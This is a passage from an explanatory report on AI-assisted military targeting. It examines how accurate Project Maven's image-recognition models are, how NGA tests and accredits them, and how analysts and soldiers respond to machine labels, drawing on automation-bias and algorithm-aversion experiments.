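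Putting data on one screen can also prevent errors outside image analysis. A planner who can see friendly troops and civilian populations on the same map as a proposed target is more likely to notice a conflict than one who has to request that information from another office. Software can copy coordinates from the target record to the strike order without anyone retyping them. Probasco describes the manual process as open to error at every stage.

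The strongest argument for AI is the time it could save. If analysts spent only 3 percent of their time on analysis, as Cukor recalled, a case that took 100 minutes got 3 minutes of thought. Suppose software cuts the other 97 minutes, spent collecting data, to 7. In the same 100 minutes, an analyst could then handle ten cases with 3 minutes of thought each, or five cases with 13 minutes each, which is five times the output with more than four times the scrutiny per case. In 13 minutes, an analyst can open older images, look for a school's website and ask a colleague.

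Whether AI makes targeting safer depends partly on how commanders use the time it saves. The public examples mostly emphasize smaller staffs and more targets rather than more careful checking. The 18th Airborne Corps presented its gain as a smaller staff, and the Pentagon presents the Iran campaign as 13,000 targets in 38 days. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, which would give each member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per decision. Those decisions include rejecting targets as well as choosing them, so a faster cell could in principle reject more bad ones.

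CSIS says the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but doesn't measure either. Stanley has said that he worries about mistakes as the pace increases, and that his office tests its algorithms diligently. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the additional AI use had produced in the Iran war.

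## How accurate are the models, and who tests them?

The Pentagon has published no recent figures for how often Maven's models are right. Older figures for US military models range from about 25% to 80%, depending on the place, the weather and what the testers counted. Most of these figures reached the public through journalists. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) points out that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. NGA has run a programme to accredit computer-vision models since 2024, but has released few details of the results.

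### The published figures

The best-known figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

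OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise at the corps's base in North Carolina on a summer evening in 2020, in which a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. An identification rate measures how often the software names such an object correctly, not whether the object is a lawful or sensible target. The two summaries of Bloomberg's figures also leave out how well the analysts did in bad weather. People struggle with haze and snow too, so it would be unfair to compare Maven's 30% with the analysts' 84%.

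A claim that a model "correctly identified 60%" of objects could refer to recall, the share of real objects that it found, or to precision, the share of its detections that were correct. Low recall is the bigger problem for someone estimating the enemy's strength, and low precision is worse for someone choosing what to strike.

Maven's earliest results show how far recall and precision can differ. A week after its first combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Yet Kraus, reviewing Katrina Manson's history of the project, writes that more than half of its early detections in Somalia were wrong. The figures may come from different months, but both could be true of the same model on the same day. If it found 80 of 100 people and vehicles but also mistook 90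 rocks and bushes for them, its recall would be 80% and its precision 47% (80 of 170 detections).

Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. At that rate, a satellite image of an area 10 km square would have about 1,000 false detections. If the same area held 100 real vehicles and the model found every one, only one detection in 11 would be right. The review does not give the confidence threshold, so analysts may have hidden many of the weaker detections.

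Statements since then report improvement but give no accuracy figures. NGA credits Maven with improving its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but does not specify the objects, conditions or people in the comparison. CSIS writes that by all accounts the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth said the best way to judge the year was by how quickly NGA ran its models.

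The models have very probably improved, because NGA has produced millions of new labels and computer vision has advanced a great deal since those tests. But the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, wrote in January that algorithms can outdo people in scale "but not necessarily in accuracy". In August, *Sensing the Threat* (2026), by SCSP, a think tank that promotes US technology, found that intelligence and defence organisations still relied mostly on people to analyse imagery. SCSP blames the institutions, arguing that the technology is ready. Another possible reason is that analysts have seen the models make too many mistakes. Determining which explanation is right would require current error rates.

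### A new place or season

The largest published drop in accuracy came when models were moved from one country to another. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan had a rate of only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of across dusty yellow ground. This kind of difference between the images used in training and those encountered in use is called domain shift.

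A person who can pick out a man against sand can usually pick him out against trees, because people know what a man looks like. But a network learns whatever features separated "person" from "background" in its training images. If a dark shape on pale ground was a reliable clue in every Afghan image, the network would learn to rely heavily on that clue, which would be nearly useless in a jungle. The radar models described earlier made the same kind of mistake when they identified vehicles from the surrounding ground.

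In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the first models were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. They also performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, which matters because a commander needs to know which tanks can still fight.

American staff responded by collecting more satellite images and asking technology companies to retrain the models overnight. They used the long column of Russian armour heading for Kyiv as training material, and the models began to find vehicles. This shows that developers can partly repair domain shift within days if they have fresh images with enough examples. Such retraining may also create a new bias, because a model that learned from vehicles lined up on a road could do worse on a tank parked under trees, so testers would need images of both.

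Images taken from a different angle can reduce a model's accuracy as much as images from a different country. In the radar tests described earlier, widening the gap between the training and test angles cut average accuracy by more than half.

### Weather, small objects and rare ones

Bad weather can hide or distort the features a model relies on. Haze lowers contrast, snow covers markings and edges, and a cloud's shadow can look like an object. In Somalia in 2017, Maven's algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. The next year, in Afghanistan, they identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud, but their images need a separate model, which makes errors of its own.

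Small objects show less detail in an image, and the Beihang University detector scored less than half as high on them as on large ones. Sharper images help but usually cover less ground, so an agency has to choose between searching a wide area and identifying objects reliably.

Rare objects are difficult to detect because developers lack examples. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. When Maven's team tried to build a model that could find submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The Navy resisted at first but eventually supplied the data, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, ports, buoys and infrared systems.

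Models are also hard to test on rare objects. Suppose testers have images of only 20 launchers of one type, and the model finds 18. Its measured recall is 90%, but with so few examples the true figure could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If it found 180 of 200, the range would narrow to between 85% and 94%. A buyer who sees only the 90% figure for each test can't tell that the first result is much less certain.

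### Wrong labels

A model learns its labellers' mistakes. If the people who labelled 10,000 training images were right only as often as the 18th Airborne Corps's analysts, 1,600 labels would be wrong. The real error rate should be lower, because labellers have more time than analysts in an exercise and somebody usually checks their work. But some images are hard to label even then, and the annotators in the SQuID test described earlier often disagreed.

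Random labelling mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. If labellers confuse trucks and launchers at random, the errors partly average out over a large training set. But if they always label one kind of crane as a launcher, the model will learn to do the same.

Wrong labels also distort the test. Suppose the answers come from analysts who are right 84% of the time. A perfect model would score only 84%, because it would be marked wrong wherever the analysts erred, while a model that copied all their mistakes would score 100%. Testing on imagery of an exercise avoids this problem, because the organisers know what they parked in each field.

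NGA plans to turn its analysts' routine observations into training labels. If an analyst accepts a wrong label from the model and that label goes into the next training set, the next model will be more likely to repeat the error. Developers can limit this risk by having a second person label some of the images without seeing the model's label.

### Confidence scores that overstate certainty

In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time, although it reported 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," said Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence, who blamed the training data. Defense One reported that the model had learned from images of a single missile taken at an angle, and that the Air Force then used it on images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead.

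The false confidence of such a model is worse for its users than its low accuracy. A user who saw four detections with scores of 0.9 would expect three or four to be real, but on average only one would be. If the scores had been 0.25, the user would have known to check all four.

Scores are calibrated if, among all detections with score s, a share s is correct:

P(correct | score = s) = s

To test this, developers sort detections into groups with similar scores. They then compare each group's average score with the share that was right, and average the gaps:

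Calibration error = Σ (nᵢ ÷ N) × |aᵢ − sᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of detections in group i, N is the total, aᵢ is the share that was right and sᵢ is the average score. Suppose 400 detections have a score of 0.9 and 100 of them are right, while 600 have a score of 0.3 and 180 are right. The gap between the average score and the share that was right is 0.65 in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26. This average is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show that all the error here is in the high scores, which people are most likely to act on.

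Developers can correct scores without retraining the model. They convert a score to log-odds, z = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), and use labelled images to fit two numbers, a and b, in

corrected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az + b))

The number a stretches or shrinks the differences between scores, and b moves them all up or down. A common shortcut uses only a, but this could not have corrected the Air Force model. A score of 0.9 has a z of about 2.2, and shrinking z towards zero can never bring the score below 0.5. Developers would also have needed b, and labelled images from the new viewpoint to fit it.

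Corrected scores also become inaccurate where the objects are rarer than in the test set, for the same reason that precision fell in the launcher example. If half the objects in the test set were launchers, a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1 that an object was a launcher. Where one object in 1,000 is a launcher, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1%.

### Why a high benchmark score may not carry over

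A benchmark score is an average over one collection of images. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, Maven's training data emphasised deserts. If a test set had the same bias, with 900 Afghan images and 100 from the Philippines, a model with the success rates above would score 66% overall. A commander in the Philippines who saw only that figure would expect more than twice the model's actual success rate there. Separate scores for each region, season and type of object would show the weakness.

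When developers test many models and keep the best scorers, luck also inflates the winners' scores. In 2021 and 2022, Maven's developers narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. If 1,500 models each had a true success rate of 60%, and each was tested on its own random set of 100 images, the best would score about 76% by luck alone. If all the models were tested on the same images, their luck would be more similar and the effect smaller. Testers can remove the effect by retesting the winners on images that weren't used to choose them.

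The equipment a model runs on may change too. Maven's team took models built to find objects such as tanks in satellite images and adapted them to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. Manson says the models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but that automatic target recognition on the drones has not been successful. Part of the problem was that algorithms arrived late, Pentagon offices fought each other, and each type of drone needed its own integration work. Buyers can learn little about these problems from a score measured on a laboratory computer.

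### Camouflage, decoys and fabricated images

Enemies deliberately try to fool the models, including with camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones for the front. He told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front, "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks it works well in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open.

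That is one developer's estimate, and it concerns drones flying near their targets, so it cannot be applied directly to satellites. Livingstone presents Maven's 60% as support for the estimate, but neither the article nor DeepLearning.AI's summary mentions camouflage in that test. Still, the Ukrainian companies have strong reasons to know when their own products fail. Every company that spoke to Livingstone leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

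Good camouflage can also make a test score too high, because the test doesn't count vehicles that the labellers missed. Suppose an area holds 100 vehicles and the labellers miss 40 that are well hidden. A model that finds 54 of the other 60 scores 90% recall, though it found only 54% of all the vehicles. Testers can avoid this by hiding their own vehicles at recorded positions.

Camouflage makes a model miss real vehicles, and decoys make it report false ones. Decoys also fool people. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2022 that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. If a model searches images faster than a person, it can also find decoys faster, which makes them more useful to an enemy when nobody checks the detections. Infrared or radar may expose a decoy that looks real in a photograph. Its behaviour may also expose it,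 because a launcher that never moves or receives supplies is suspicious.

Researchers have found that certain printed patterns can make a detector miss or mislabel the object that carries them, even though a person may still recognise it easily. These patterns usually work best against the model they were designed for, and lose some of their effect when the distance, light or angle changes. Developers can defend against them by including altered objects in training, comparing models of different designs, and keeping details of the model secret. A person can also catch the error by looking at the image, if the software shows it and not just a label on a map.

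Satellite images can themselves be fabricated. In 2021 Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and colleagues used a neural network to make fake satellite images of part of Tacoma that resembled Seattle or Beijing. Image generators have improved greatly since then. A fake image could show a base that doesn't exist or hide a real one, and training a model on it could introduce errors.

The danger from fake images depends on how they arrive. An enemy would find it much harder to insert a fake image into a US satellite's direct feed than to post one on social media. But Manson says the Maven Smart System can also take in open-source data once it has the right authorisation. An agency can require digital signatures that reveal whether anyone has changed an image since the satellite operator released it. Analysts can check whether the shadows fit the stated time and ask for a second satellite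 to photograph the same place. Software that detects fakes also helps, but it is trained on images from known generators and may fail on images from a new one, which is another example of domain shift.

### How NGA approves a model

In August 2024 Whitworth announced a pilot programme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). It was meant to set a government standard for judging how robust and reliable computer-vision models are, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). SpaceNews reported that NGA also wanted to manage risk better and make models more trustworthy.

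The criteria cover accuracy, reliability and compliance with security rules, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Each model also needs a standard NGA model card. In the AI industry, a model card is a short description of what a model is for, what data it learned from, how it scored and where it is likely to fail. When the article was published, NGA had accredited two models, one from its own Maven programme and one from a partner in the intelligence community.

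In 2026 the agency opened the process more widely by inviting companies to join a "computer vision model accreditation campaign", in which it would validate their algorithms over 90 days, SpaceNews reported in May. Companies with accredited models could have an advantage when competing for contracts, because the government would consider the models vetted for operational use.

This gives companies a reason to submit their models and spares each military buyer from designing its own test. It may also lead companies to tune their models to whatever NGA measures, which the agency can counter by keeping the test images secret and replacing them regularly. NGA's public descriptions of the programme do not include a pass mark, the scores of accredited models, or the regions and weather in the test.

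Accreditation is slow compared with how quickly models change. In Ukraine, developers retrained models overnight, and the 18th Airborne Corps's developers worked in 90-day cycles. If NGA takes 90 days to examine a version, developers may have a replacement ready by the time that version passes. Requiring the full process for every update would delay fixes, but letting every update inherit its predecessor's approval would make the approval meaningless. One compromise would be to run a short automatic test on each update and a full examination when the model moves to a new region, sensor or use.

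How accurate a model needs to be depends on its use. Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* reports that NGA is seeking at least 90% accuracy, with a goal of 99% in some cases, for software that draws roads and buildings on maps. Even at 99%, a map of a million buildings would contain about 10,000 errors, which is acceptable for many maps but not for a no-strike list. Some people argued to Manson that a weak model would be good enough in wartime in an area of sea that civilian ships had been given time to leave. If any ship still there is probably hostile, the model only needs to detect that something is there. That argument would fail if a fishing boat had missed the warning, and it would fail completely in a city.

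NGA also offers training in responsible AI for developers and users. It asks everyone who takes the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly, according to an NGA press release. The training may make people more careful, but it doesn't measure how well a model works.

### Testing after deployment

A model can become less accurate after approval, even if nobody changes it, because armies repaint their vehicles, build new types and learn to hide better. Testing therefore has to continue while the model is in use.

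Exercises are one way to test the models. The Scarlet Dragon exercises served as operational tests of the Maven Smart System, according to Probasco. But exercises mostly take place on familiar ranges, and the people playing the enemy may not work as hard to hide as a real enemy would.

Everyday use also produces data on accuracy if the software records which labels analysts confirm. If they reject 300 of 1,000 detections, the model's precision is about 70%, assuming the analysts are right. These records are almost no use for measuring recall, because nobody reviews the objects the model missed.

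To measure what the model misses, people have to search some images in full, though not many. If analysts examine 300 randomly chosen tiles and find no missed vehicles, they can be 95% confident that the model misses vehicles in fewer than about 1% of tiles. They would have to repeat this in each region and season. They would also learn little about how often the model misses rare objects such as missile launchers, because few of the tiles would contain one.

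The most serious errors should become apparent after strikes, but the military does not always keep the records needed to trace them. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about one deadly strike, a spokesperson said the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI. If nobody can connect a strike with the model that helped find its target, developers cannot learn from the result. A log of the model version, the original image, the confidence score and the person who confirmed the label would solve most of this problem.

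In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to roughly half its size, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The office independently checks whether major weapons and other systems work under realistic conditions. It does not run NGA's accreditation programme, and there is no public evidence that the cut changed any test of Maven. But the cut left fewer independent experts to examine complete systems while the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI.

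A second set of cuts affected people who study civilian harm. According to Livingstone, in early 2026 Hegseth cut the workforce of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. These staff did not test models, but their investigations could show that a building labelled as military was something else, which testers have few other ways to learn.

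### Testing the model and its user together

Even a perfect measurement of the model would not show how well an analyst works with it. To illustrate, we can use the figures of 84% for analysts and 60% for Maven and assume that their errors are independent.

| How the two combine | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Analyst works alone | 84% |
| Analyst always accepts the model's answer | 60% |
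| The pair is right whenever either one is right | 94% |
| The pair is right only when both are right | 50% |

The third row requires an analyst who can always tell which answer is correct when the two disagree. In the second, the analyst contributes nothing. A real team's result depends on how people respond to the model's errors, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

How detections appear on screen matters too. Manson explained in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that Maven's first detections in Somalia flickered. The software assessed each video frame separately, so it found an object in some frames but not in others. If a model finds a person in 80% of frames, the box around that person will be missing from about six frames in every second of ordinary video. The software also flagged far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

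Maven's staff then had to decide whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob. A blob could hide something carried on the person's shoulder, such as a weapon. The choice of marker would change the analyst's accuracy but not the model's.

Comparing a model with a human on only one case can also be misleading. *Point, click, destroy* describes a drone strike that was about to begin when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When staff later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This shows how a model could save a life. But the staff tested this clip because a person had been slow, and the review does not report how many bystanders Maven missed in other clips, or whether an analyst would have noticed the box Maven drew around the shepherd among many false ones.

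A fairer trial would give similar images to analysts working alone, to the model alone and to analysts with the model. It would include the usual time pressure, some known model errors and a realistic share of real targets. A trial can easily include too many real targets. If nine in ten detections are correct, analysts can do well by accepting everything, and their score won't show how they would cope in an area where ten of every 11 are false.

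## Do analysts and officers trust the machine too much?

Nobody has published a trial of analysts working with Maven's models, so the evidence on trust comes from experiments with other tools and from the history of other weapons. In the experiments, people followed some of the machine's mistakes but also tended to discount its advice, and soldiers mostly trusted it less than critics had feared. Those experiments lasted minutes or hours, whereas US Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003, the clearest military case of too much trust, had years to form the habit.

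### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to overlook evidence that the automation missed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission by confirming the label "launcher" on a crane whose boom is visible in the image. It is an error of omission if the analyst misses a launcher in a yard because the model drew no box there and the analyst never looked.

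Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An analyst who has seen a model mistake clouds for school buses may dismiss its next ten detections, including one of a real tank.

A bad outcome alone doesn't prove either of these. Someone who accepts a wrong detection from a model that is right 99% of the time may just be unlucky. To call it bias, a researcher has to know how reliable the machine was, what the person knew about that, and whether the person could have spotted the mistake. Some of the experiments below are weak on these points.

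Over-reliance also includes assuming that software performs a check that it does not. For example, a planner might see a building on the map and assume that somebody has recently verified its record. None of the experiments tested this, although it matters for the Minab strike.

### What unchecked acceptance costs

In the missile-launcher example, the model flagged 90 launchers and 999 other objects. Suppose an analyst reviews all 1,089 and has the same error rates as the model, but makes errors independently of it. The review then improves the list as much as the independent second sensor did. About 81 launchers and 10 other objects remain, and precision rises from 8.3% to 89%.

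Now suppose the analyst accepts half the detections without looking and reviews the rest properly. The final list has about 85 launchers and 504 other objects, a precision of 14.5%. In general, if the analyst accepts a share u of the detections unchecked,

Precision = (81 + 9u) ÷ (91 + 998u)

The share of the analyst's final list that is correct falls to about 50% when u is 0.07, even though the analyst carefully checks 93 of every 100 detections and accepts the other 7 unchecked.

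| What the analyst does | Launchers kept | False detections kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Reviews everything | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Accepts half unchecked, reviews the rest | 85 | 504 | 14.5% |
| Rejects half unchecked, reviews the rest | 40 | 5 | 89% |

The last row shows the effect of aversion. The list is as precise as the careful reviewer's but leaves out half the launchers the careful reviewer would have kept. A headquarters that measured only precision would not detect these omissions.

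An analyst who looks at every detection may still not judge each one independently, because the analyst usually sees the label first. If the word "launcher" makes the analyst accept 10% of the false detections instead of 1%, about 100 of them are accepted along with the 81 launchers, and precision is 45%. One analyst would also have only about 26 seconds per detection to finish all 1,089 in an eight-hour shift.

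The 10 launchers the model missed aren't in the table. A person who reviews only the model's detections can't find them, however carefully they work.

### Trained analysts with radar images

Two experiments gave trained image analysts radar images with machine-made marks. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2015), from the University of Haifa and the Israeli Air Force, recruited 12 of the air force's expert radar analysts. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some targets and some distractors, cut from the MSTAR collection and inserted into background scenes. Red rectangles marked the objects that a simulated recognition system had picked out. The researchers told the analysts what share of the marks were correct (80%, 50% or 33%) and compared the analysts' results on the marked images with their results on unmarked mirror images of the same scenes.

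| Correct marks | Targets found with marks | Targets found without | Distractors chosen with marks | Distractors chosen without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

With good marks, the analysts found more targets but also chose more distractors. With bad marks, they chose fewer of both. To separate skill from willingness to call something a target, the team used a measure from signal detection theory:

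d′ = z(share of targets found) − z(share of distractors chosen)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. d′ goes up when an analyst gets better at telling tanks from trucks, which raises the first share relative to the second, but stays about the same if the analyst only becomes more willing to say "target", which raises both shares. The reliability of the marks had no significant effect on how much they changed d′, and the team concluded that reliability had altered the analysts' willingness to say "target" rather than their ability. With 12 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on ability.

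The analysts rightly trusted the good marks more than the bad ones. Even so, they found only 52% of the targets with the worst marks, compared with 66% when they had no help. They also had information about the marks' accuracy that a Maven user may lack, because a model's confidence scores can overstate its accuracy.

The second experiment is relevant to errors of omission. In *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2008) gave 25 expert analysts 72 radar images each. About 80% of the marks were correct, and about 80% of the targets were marked. The analysts were told to examine every vehicle, marked or not. Nine of them then did a shorter version while a camera tracked their eyes. They examined the marked vehicles more thoroughly than the unmarked ones and never looked at about 6% of the vehicles, or nearly one in an image with 14. They also went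 back to vehicles they had already dismissed, apparently because they had lost track.

The result shows that an instruction to look at everything is not enough, even for experts in a quiet laboratory who know their eye movements are being recorded. It doesn't establish that the marks caused the skipping, because people miss things in crowded images anyway and the study didn't track eye movements on the same task without marks.

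### Surveys of cadets and the public

Larger experiments have used people with no training in image analysis. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. In most rounds, they then received an adviser's opinion and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

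Participants' willingness to switch to the AI's answer depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

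That pattern is about switching answers, though, and switching to a right answer is not a mistake. Deferring may even have been sensible, because participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than a coin toss, and many of them had read in the survey that their adviser had undergone extensive testing. They also deferred to humans, and when the survey described the adviser as well tested, they switched most often for a human.

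For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

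Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the trials counted, and the public did so in 9.0%, but those trials include ones in which the AI was right. When the team looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to how often the public switched.

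The paper also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures look unreliable. They are meant to measure how often people rejected correct advice that contradicted their first answer. But 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so there were about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, received matching AI advice and kept the same answer would then count as averse. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower. The rates of automation bias are probably somewhat too low for a similar reason, because participants who were already wrong could not be misled.

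The gap between cadets and the public is more trustworthy, but it has several possible causes. Kahn and colleagues point to military education and training in AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% right during practice, compared with 52% for the public. They took the survey three years after the public did, when many people had learned from using ChatGPT that AI makes things up. Only 45% of invited cadets completed the survey.

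### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

The largest military study suggests that personnel are reluctant to rely on AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested how it affected decisions in combat scenarios. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike might harm many civilians. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

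This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a computer proposes, but it doesn't show whether their caution was a mistake. It was reasonable to demand more from the machine before risking civilian lives if it was less reliable than a human analyst, or if the soldiers couldn't tell whether it was. For the same reason, an explanation that makes people accept more recommendations is an improvement only if the extra recommendations are right.

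Australian officer cadets mostly ignored the machine in an experiment reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army paper (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The cadets watched video clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared near friendly troops. Each cadet played a gunner 500 metres away and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels of the kind a computer-vision model produces, either right or wrong, and others had none. The labels showed no effect on the first 54 cadets. The team suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so it darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 more cadets.

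The labels still made no significant difference. In the clips where the person carried a rifle or a camera, the cadets' decisions were right this often:

| Label | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

The camera had an unusual shape, and many cadets mistook it for a weapon. In one comparison on clear footage, the team's statistical model estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision when the person held a rifle and a 32% chance when the person held the camera. The model estimated a single effect of labels for both objects, so it could not show whether a correct label helped with the camera in particular. Cadets were usually confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones.

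Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. That was reasonable here, because the experiment used right and wrong labels equally often. A real model that was wrong half the time would be useless. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time.

### Why the results differ

The participants did very different work, and only Setter and colleagues' two experiments gave trained image analysts real overhead imagery.

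| Study | Who took part | What they looked at | Response to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setter and colleagues, reliability test | 12 radar analysts | Real radar images of vehicles, planted in scenes | Called more objects targets when marks were reliable |
| Setter and colleagues, eye-tracking | 25 radar analysts, nine with eye-tracking | Radar images of vehicles | Looked longer at marked vehicles and skipped 6% of all vehicles |
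| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Pictures of aircraft | Switched most with moderate knowledge of AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Pictures of aircraft | Cadets followed wrong advice less than the public |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Replica of a targeting system | Distrusted it, especially when civilians were at risk |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 officer cadets | Video from ground level | Mostly ignored it |

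The stakes explain part of the contrast. The Israeli participants were deciding about strikes and could see that civilians might die. An analyst confirming labels on trucks has no such warning, even though someone may use one of those labels to plan a strike the next day. Caution among the people who approve strikes therefore doesn't show that analysts are equally careful, and an officer may rely on a label that an analyst hardly looked at.

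People also rely on a machine more when they can't see well. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer in the harder rounds. When the Australian team blurred its footage, fewer cadets said the labels had no effect on them. Poor images are hard for models too, so analysts may most want Maven's help when it is least reliable.

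Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. People using a tool that is almost always right have little reason to check it and get little practice at finding mistakes, whereas frequent errors keep users alert, as the Australian cadets showed.

Better models are still usually worth having. Suppose a poor model is wrong in 50 of every 100 detections and its users catch 90% of the mistakes, so 5 get through. A good model is wrong in only 2 of every 100, so even if its users become complacent and catch just 10% of the mistakes, fewer than 2 get through. The result is better despite much worse over-reliance, unless the unit responds by processing three times as many detections. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) accordingly treats these systems'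 effect on human judgement separately from the increase they cause in the number and speed of attacks.

Explanations can raise or lower trust. They made the Israeli participants less averse to AI, but Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations encouraged misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. Busy people may not use explanations. In the eye-tracking experiment, some versions of the display had a window with reference pictures of each vehicle. Analysts rarely looked at it, used it less as they went on, and did no better with it.

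None of the experiments reproduced the conditions of a long campaign. The cadets finished the aircraft survey in a median of 12 minutes. Some of the Australian participants complained that the clips were too slow to feel urgent, and none had been awake all night. Participants also knew researchers were studying their decisions, which probably makes people more careful. In an operations centre, an analyst may confirm hundreds of labels a day for months, with a commander waiting, and hear about a mistake only if someone investigates the strike.

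Reports from real operations are mixed. Analysts in Somalia gave up on Maven's first detections, which was reasonable because the tool was bad. In Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender to search data on suspected militants and recommend targets. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader beneath Schneier's post, mentions reports that many operators trusted Lavender enough to approve its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the rules would be more at fault than the operators' psychology, and testing individual operators would not reveal the problem.

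### Patriot and Aegis

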